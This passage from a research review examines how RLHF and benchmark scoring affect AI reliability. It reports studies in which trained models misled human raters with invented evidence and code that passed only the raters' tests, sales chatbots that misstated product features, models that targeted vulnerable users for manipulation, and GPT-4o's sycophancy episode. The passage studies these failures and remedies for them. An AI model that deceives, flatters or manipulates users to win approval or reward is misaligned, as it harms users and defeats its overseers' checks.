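| Programming | Whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem |

Too few human ratings of programs existed to train a reward model, so the team instead designed a reward to imitate raters, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

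Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each group judged both models' answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The team had already dismissed candidates who were careless or who simply agreed with the model. It paid more for correct judgements, with readers earning $3 for a right one and $1.50 for a wrong one. These raters were probably more careful than most people who compare chatbots for free.

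### More approval without more right answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The table gives the other results, with the first column in percentage points and the rest in per cent.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before | After | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
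| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The team calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With about 100 such questions in each setting, each increase is roughly three times its standard error. The programming result is less certain than this suggests, because it depends on only ten raters. Nine of them made more errors after the model's training, but the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

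With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. Approval rose by 6 points while the false positive rate rose by 24, so raters must also have approved fewer right answers. If half of the model's answers were right, which is roughly what one would expect here, the incentive for accuracy from the previous section, a − f, equals 1 minus twice the raters' error rate. It fell from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward and from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general one. If these raters had rated another round of answers under the same time limit, they would have rewarded wrong answers more than right ones in the task-specific setting.

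Raters put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers were also more likely to be completely confident that a wrong answer was right when it came from the RLHF model.

The raters' written comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was often irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The RLHF model argued consistently. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

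The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but that model's programs often failed the rater's first test. This pattern is to be expected, because the reward counted only the two easiest tests.

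Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading model's arguments remained unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often chose "unsure". The training method could therefore improve accuracy, and the choice of reward explained the different results.

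The team also tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model could not recognize its wrong answers any better than the raters could, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

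### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward, using the original code. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

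The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. A model that found the answer whenever the text contained it, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 56% of the time. The original model was already right about 52% of the time, so even a very good reward could hardly have made it much more accurate, unless the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

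The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention this. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, without the story, but a reader could easily miss it.

They then corrected the experiment. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an option instead of afterwards. They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the original cuts to the text.

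| Version | What the model and reward model saw | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Start of the story; no story | About 52% | About 50% |
| New model and prompts only | Start of the story; no story | Near chance | Near chance |
| All corrections | Whole story; whole story | 49% | 72% |

With all the corrections, accuracy and reward rose together. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in access to the story. A reward model trained on public votes, which are not a strict test of truth, was enough to improve accuracy greatly once it could compare the argument with the text.

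The 23-point gain probably overstates how much RLHF taught the model. A model that can read the whole story should beat chance when choosing between two options. Chandna and colleagues attribute the low starting score to limited supervised tuning, so RLHF may have mostly brought out reading skills that Llama 3.1 already had.

They also conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, but their own middle row contradicts this. In that version the text was still missing, yet accuracy no longer fell. The new model or the new prompts must have stopped the decline, but they changed both together, so their results can't separate the two effects. They also count a run as reward hacking only if reward rises and accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises without a matching rise in accuracy. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays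 near chance would still fit that claim.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of human raters. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody tested whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. RLHF could make a model right more often and also make its remaining errors harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues think a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, which would make harder-to-spot errors less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

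The critics corrected one of the three settings. They expect the same problem in the setting with the task-specific reward model, which had the same blind spot, but they didn't re-run it. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They found milder faults in the programming setting. The code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

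### What survives the criticism

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. Real raters can't check a long article for every answer they judge, so the team imitated this by withholding the story from the reward model. It also said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford the computing power to train on long ones. The team had not told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception, and it still considers the behaviour unintended, though it accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

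The reply is more convincing about raters' lack of time than about the missing story. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so someone with three minutes can read perhaps a fifth of it. But they can still catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, which the reward model couldn't do. The reply also does little to justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, since people who ask a chatbot about a document normally give it the document.

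The experiment better represents questions like the birthday one, where the model doesn't know the answer and the judge can't look it up. There, RLHF made the model's guesses more persuasive, as we would expect when training rewards approval. The result applies widely if, as the original team believes, real training often resembles this situation. The critics think it applies only where developers fail to provide information they could have provided, and that it is little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

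Two results hold on either view. People with the full passage and a financial reason to be right accepted about two-thirds or more of the RLHF models' wrong answers. Experienced students accepted wrong programs nearly half the time when the programs came from a model trained on the two easiest tests for each problem. No later human study seems to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with the reading faults fixed.

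### A shopping assistant that could see the answer

Models can also learn to mislead when they have all the relevant information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop where a chatbot advises customers on three products. The customer needs one particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but can't see the specifications. The chatbot can see a table of features, some marked as not specified.

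The feedback in this experiment came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. The team used 10,000 of these choices to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The simulated customers chose before finding out whether the product had the feature they needed.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2025), by largely the same team, examines what these models say. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, on questions about the cheapest of the three products.

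| What the chatbot's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before | After | Said it was uncertain, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 |

Before the training, the model honestly replied that it didn't know in 62% of the cases where the table didn't specify the feature. Afterwards, it did so in only 10%. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way.

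The model doesn't seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers asked it directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether a product had the feature, and compared the probability it gave with what it had told the customer. They summarise the comparison in an index,

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and the claim, counted as 1 if the model told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it didn't. The index is 0 when claims depend entirely on the model's stated belief and 1 when they have nothing to do with it. It rose by 0.285 after the training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it. They acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

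More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction score, an increase of 48%, apparently in percentage points. Replies that used true statements to mislead, which the researchers call paltering, rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. A simulated evaluator gave the satisfaction scores and another language model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language, so these figures don't measure real people's satisfaction or judgement.

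People took part only to check the judge model's labels. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each reply for each kind of misleading language, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The judge model matched the majority in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. A second study found higher agreement, but its 300 participants had read the judge model's reasoning first, which probably influenced them. The results in the table are more reliable than the figures for misleading language because they come from comparing a specific claim with a specific entry in the product data.

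The effect was also much smaller outside the simulated shop. On 2,400 scenarios involving other assistants, such as financial advisers and health consultants, the four types of misleading language each rose by 8 to 10%, and on political questions by 4 to 10%. On a standard test of hallucination, the average score fell only from 0.44 to 0.43. The large changes came from training on one narrow task that rewarded enthusiasm. Simulated customers may also be easier to fool than real ones. When Wu ran the swapped-answer test on language models, the models noticed the swaps mainly by matching text, and they missed more than half of the swaps once Wu removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt.

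Liang and colleagues tested some of their models on 200 real people. Half used the chatbot described above. The others used one trained on feedback that simulated customers gave after finding out whether the product met their needs. Participants rated the chatbot twice, immediately after the conversation and again after those who had bought something learned whether it had the required feature.

| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
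|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants initially liked both chatbots about equally, and only the outcome revealed that one had been misleading them. Nobody used the original, untrained model, so the study can't show whether the training made people easier to mislead. It does show that the ratings people give right after a conversation can completely fail to reflect a large difference in honesty. Developers who collect only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

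### Feedback from users

Feedback from paid raters and feedback from users create different incentives. Paid raters follow instructions and usually have no personal stake in the answer, and developers can test them, train them and drop the careless ones. Users know what they wanted and may find out later whether the advice worked, but they rate only when they choose to, and they may click thumbs-up because a reply flattered them. The feedback in the shopping experiment is more like users' than raters', and so is the general reward in the reading experiment, because its reward model was trained on votes from website visitors. Chandna and colleagues, who stress this difference, agree that training on user feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but they doubt that the reading experiment is good evidence about training on paid raters' judgements.

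A model may also learn to treat different users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour.

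There is also some evidence from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a "Love" button, and compares three versions of a chatbot on at least a million prompts each. The more weight the training gave to this prediction, the more Love reactions the chatbot received. With the highest weight, however, it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The training seemed mainly to change the chatbot's personality, and the result provides little evidence about whether its answers were true.

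The best-known case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

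The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

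This account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, and OpenAI published no figures on whether the model's factual answers got worse. It is evidence about excessive agreement, which is only one kind of unreliability. It also doesn't show that feedback from paid raters causes the same problem. OpenAI's main reward had been restraining the behaviour, though the company doesn't say how much of that reward came from human judgements.

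The case is better evidence of how developers test their models. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It was judging the model by the same kind of approval it had used to train it. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its evaluations of those two problems mostly to track progress.

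## Knowing when not to answer

A model can be reliable even on questions it can't solve, if it declines to answer them or states how unsure it is. To do either, it needs an estimate of its own chance of being right, and training has to reward it for reporting that estimate. Base models estimate this fairly well, at least on multiple-choice questions. Tuning tends to distort these estimates and to discourage models from expressing doubt, but developers can reverse much of this when they know the right answers during training.

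### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in the GPT-4 report of 2023. OpenAI took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave each option from A to D. It then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were right. Probability and accuracy matched closely in the base model, but much less well after post-training, which covers everything done after pretraining.

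GPT-4's average exam accuracy hardly changed after post-training, but its probabilities became a worse guide to when it was right. The plots showing this cover part of one test, and they don't isolate the effect of human feedback because OpenAI's post-training combined RLHF with other methods.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model should be calibrated in the first place. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.9 on a set of two-option questions, but is right on only 70% of them. Its average loss is

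0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76

If the model lowered the probability to 0.7, its loss would fall to 0.61. A model that can reduce its loss by such a simple rescaling has not finished training.

RLHF trains a model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, which can make it overconfident without making it more accurate. Suppose the base model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, and its first choice is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5, the optimised model gives A about 95%. A was already the first choice, so first-choice accuracy stays at 70%, but the probability the model gives A is now about 25 points too high.

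*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, reports that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated at first, but that a simple adjustment, setting the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on several separate tests. Applying a temperature means dividing the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a number, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the example above, a temperature of 2.5 would lower the probability of option A from 95% to 76%.

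The same temperature worked on several tests, so RLHF had probably exaggerated the base model's estimates without erasing them. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature couldn't repair. For example, if the base model ranks answer A first but raters prefer B because it sounds better, tuning can make B the model's first choice, and no temperature setting will restore the original order.

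Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, treat the distortion as uneven and predict a separate temperature for each token. On three benchmarks, this improved calibration by 10 to 50% or more over earlier methods and kept the benefits of RLHF. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) still describes language models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but says that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning threaten this. It also notes that people mostly use temperature to vary a model's text and choose its value by intuition. These repairs therefore do little for chatbot users, who see only the words.

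### Asking for confidence in words

Users can ask a model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this on five tuned models in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). Most of the developers didn't reveal their models' probabilities, so the team estimated these by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. They then compared the estimates with the confidence the models stated. One of the more successful prompts asked for four guesses, with a probability for each. The table gives the calibration error for that prompt on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA.

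| Model | TriviaQA, repeated answers | TriviaQA, stated confidence | TruthfulQA, repeated answers | TruthfulQA, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Stated confidence was the better guide in nine of the ten comparisons, though on TruthfulQA its error was still about 0.2 or more. Asking for several guesses probably helps because considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, as it does in people. The study did not ask base models to state their confidence, so it can't show whether RLHF improved or worsened this kind of calibration.

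To decide when to abstain, a model has to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee this. Tian and colleagues measured it separately by ranking answers from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy over larger and larger shares of the list. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's stated confidence had less than half the calibration error of confidence estimated from repeated answers, but it was worse at picking out the answers to withhold, scoring 0.816 instead of 0.865. GPT-4's stated confidence was better on both measures.

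Token probabilities and stated confidence can diverge. A token probability is the chance that the model will produce a particular piece of text. "I'm 80% sure" is itself a piece of text, which the model has learned to produce in some situations, so tuning can change stated confidence without changing the token probabilities of answers, or the reverse. A model may also split its probability between "15 June" and "June 15th", so that each version looks doubtful even if the model almost always gives the right date.

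Written reasoning inflates the probability a model assigns to its final answer. Once a model has reasoned that the answer is option B, it is almost certain to write "B" next, even if the reasoning was bad. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect.

A model with accurate confidence estimates can still mislead people through its wording. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 60% sure of when the steam engine was invented and replies, without hedging, that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical one in 1712. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its user doesn't know the answer is uncertain.

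### The penalty for sounding unsure

People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer to each. They asked whether the participants would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

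When nine chat models from 2023 answered MMLU questions, only about 5% of their answers expressed any confidence or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it. With such prompts, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68% of those that expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were therefore more likely to be right, but they were still wrong too often to accept without checking.

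In a follow-up game with 50 rounds, players learned after each round whether they had been right to trust the AI. One group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and 86% of the rest, when the AI's wording was accurate. Another group instead saw five right answers with needless hedges. They chose correctly 66% of the time at first and 98% later. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that needless hedging may do less lasting harm than false certainty.

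To find out where the models' confidence came from, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched public preference datasets for emphatic and hedged language. Raters did not favor emphatic language, which appeared in 2.72% of preferred answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. But they had a slight bias against hedging, which appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. An open reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The size of the hedging penalty means little, because the test used fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. But its direction matches the raters' bias and the pattern in the GPT-3 family, where the base and instruction-tuned models hedged more often than they expressed certainty and the RLHF model did the reverse.

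Reward models also respond to confidence given as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 0 to 3 to one copy of an answer and 7 to 10 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer. Ordinary preference data seldom contain such scores, so the models had probably learned from other wording to favor confidence in general.

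Leng and colleagues then trained two small models with RLHF and concluded that it made their calibration worse, but their results are more mixed. Calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B and rose slightly in most for Mistral 7B. Llama's results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems mentioned earlier, show how a model's calibration can improve without its confidence falling. When the model reasoned before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and calibration error add up to its average stated confidence, which would be 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. Its stated confidence was near 100% throughout, so the error fell because its accuracy rose. Both before and after RLHF, its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating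 right answers from wrong ones.

They also tested two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on answers that raters preferred and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adds a correction to the reward:

2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction rewards high confidence when r is above m and low confidence when r is below m. On GSM8K, it reduced Llama's calibration error to 0.155, with 76.4% of answers right. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 0.473 to 0.329, but the model's confidence scores became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The correction seems to have lowered the model's confidence in general without teaching it which answers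 deserved less confidence.

Neither remedy needs an answer key, so both are easy to apply. But both rely on the reward to measure truth. If raters prefer a confident wrong birthday to "I don't know", these methods would train the model to be confident in the wrong date.

### When answering pays

Benchmarks discourage abstention even more strictly than raters do. Most give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A random guess at Kalai's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. "Sometime in autumn", which is true and may be all the user needs, also scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains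 invented details.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

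With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

The same rule could work for raters. If they approved of every right answer, no wrong answers and 75% of abstentions, the threshold from the earlier calculation, (d − f)/(a − f), would also be 0.75. But they would have to recognise wrong answers without the answer key that comes with a benchmark.

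Some human exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to state the threshold because, if the penalty is unstated, only a model that is always right can be best whatever the penalty is. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, and a tester can vary the threshold to check whether the model does. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. They agree that a penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

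The SimpleQA results given earlier show how much the penalty matters. The scores below are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher than the older one with any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04, but with a penalty of 1 or 3 both score below a model that never answers. The tests behind the published figures didn't state a penalty, and both models might have abstained more often with a stated one.

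The rule also assumes that a model's confidence varies sensibly from question to question. If a model gives 68% confidence on every question, it should answer all of them when the threshold is 50% and none when it is 75%.

### Training models to admit doubt

Developers can build the same idea into training. The usual verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues also had the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, and used the reward

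c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was designed for weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

If a model's best answer to a question has a 20% chance of being right and the model reports 20% confidence, its expected reward is 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. If it reports 90% confidence instead, its expected reward is about −0.45. In general, a model that accurately reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

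Not every proper scoring rule has this last property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, the same honest confidence of 20% would earn about −0.30. The model could get a higher score, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. "Separation" in the table is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

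| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Base | Six other sets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

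For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to very nearly 1 on both tests. By the same arithmetic as before, its stated confidence must have been about 100% nearly every time. Training with the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than 1 point and greatly improved calibration. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar questions, by a smaller but still large amount.

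Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

In a second experiment, with mathematics problems, the new reward again matched the old one on accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first imitated examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% for the base model. The team suspects that the imitation stage caused the model to lose some of its knowledge.

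These models always answer, so the experiments give no abstention rates. A user could set a threshold and ignore any answer that scores below it, but on unfamiliar questions, a threshold strict enough to remove most errors would also remove many right answers. The separation on these questions is 0.68, meaning that the wrong answer scores higher in about a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

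Training a model directly to abstain can also lose right answers. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, a model trained to say "I don't know" for facts it lacked avoided five wrong answers for each right one it lost. If a right answer earns one point, this trade is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer loses more than 0.2 points, as it would in almost any serious use. The lost right answers still matter to someone who would have checked the answers anyway.

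Both methods need the right answers during training, either to compute the reward or to find out which facts the model lacks. On questions nobody can check, developers have to rely on the habit carrying over from those they can check.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with known solutions. If training rewards only correct answers, saying that such a problem can't be solved never earns a reward, so one would expect these models to get worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and similar defects, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The decline extended to mathematics and science, where these models get most of their training, and larger models did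 little better than smaller ones.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also found weaker abstention in reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which cites that result, adds that the models register internally when a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state it. If so, the failure comes more from how training has taught them to respond than from an inability to recognise such problems, and a better reward should help.

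Unanswerable questions test only part of what a reliable model needs. It must also recognize when a question has an answer that it can't supply, such as Kalai's birthday. A model that learns to spot a missing number in a mathematics problem might still make up a date when asked for his birthday.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite a study that found that reasoning models can become even more overconfident when they reason for longer. That study and another they cite found that these models can improve their calibration by reflecting on their own reasoning. Both models in the SimpleQA table are reasoning models, but one abstained on 1% of questions and the other on 52%. Reasoning training evidently doesn't determine how often a model abstains, which depends on what else the developer rewards.

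The late-2026 results on AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test described earlier, support the same conclusion. The two versions of Gemini 4 with the lowest hallucination rate gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, they would score above zero if they got more than about 11% of all questions right. Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% right, would score at least 79 − 21 × 3 = 16 points per 100 questions even if it never abstained. The best current models can therefore meet a standard that both models in the SimpleQA table failed, though on a different set of questions. They can do this either by abstaining carefully or by knowing more.

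### Judging difficulty before answering

A model that decides whether to attempt a problem before working on it needs an accurate estimate of the problem's difficulty. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether 38 models could estimate the difficulty of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In a separate request, each model rated the problems from 1 to 10 for difficulty without solving them. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by rating.

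| Model's difficulty rating | Right answers | Right answers after adding an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The models could recognise the hardest problems, but on easier ones their ratings were a poor guide to whether they would succeed. If they had declined every problem in the bottom row, accuracy would have risen only from 60.0% to about 64.5%, and 38% of the answers they withheld would have been right. With a threshold of 0.75, they should on average have declined even the problems they rated easiest.

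The irrelevant passage changed neither the question nor its answer, but it reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points overall. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. The loss was largest on the problems the models had rated easiest, partly because the models got fewer of the hardest ones right to begin with. On average, the models rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.071).

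Despite the title, the study measured ratings of difficulty and did not ask the models how confident they were in their answers. It also didn't score abstentions, so a model might still have noticed its mistake while working on the problem. But the written answers gave readers little warning. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the share of right answers fell from 62.2% without the passage to 49.1% with it, while the share of responses whose final answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%.

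## Whether feedback on easy questions carries over to hard ones

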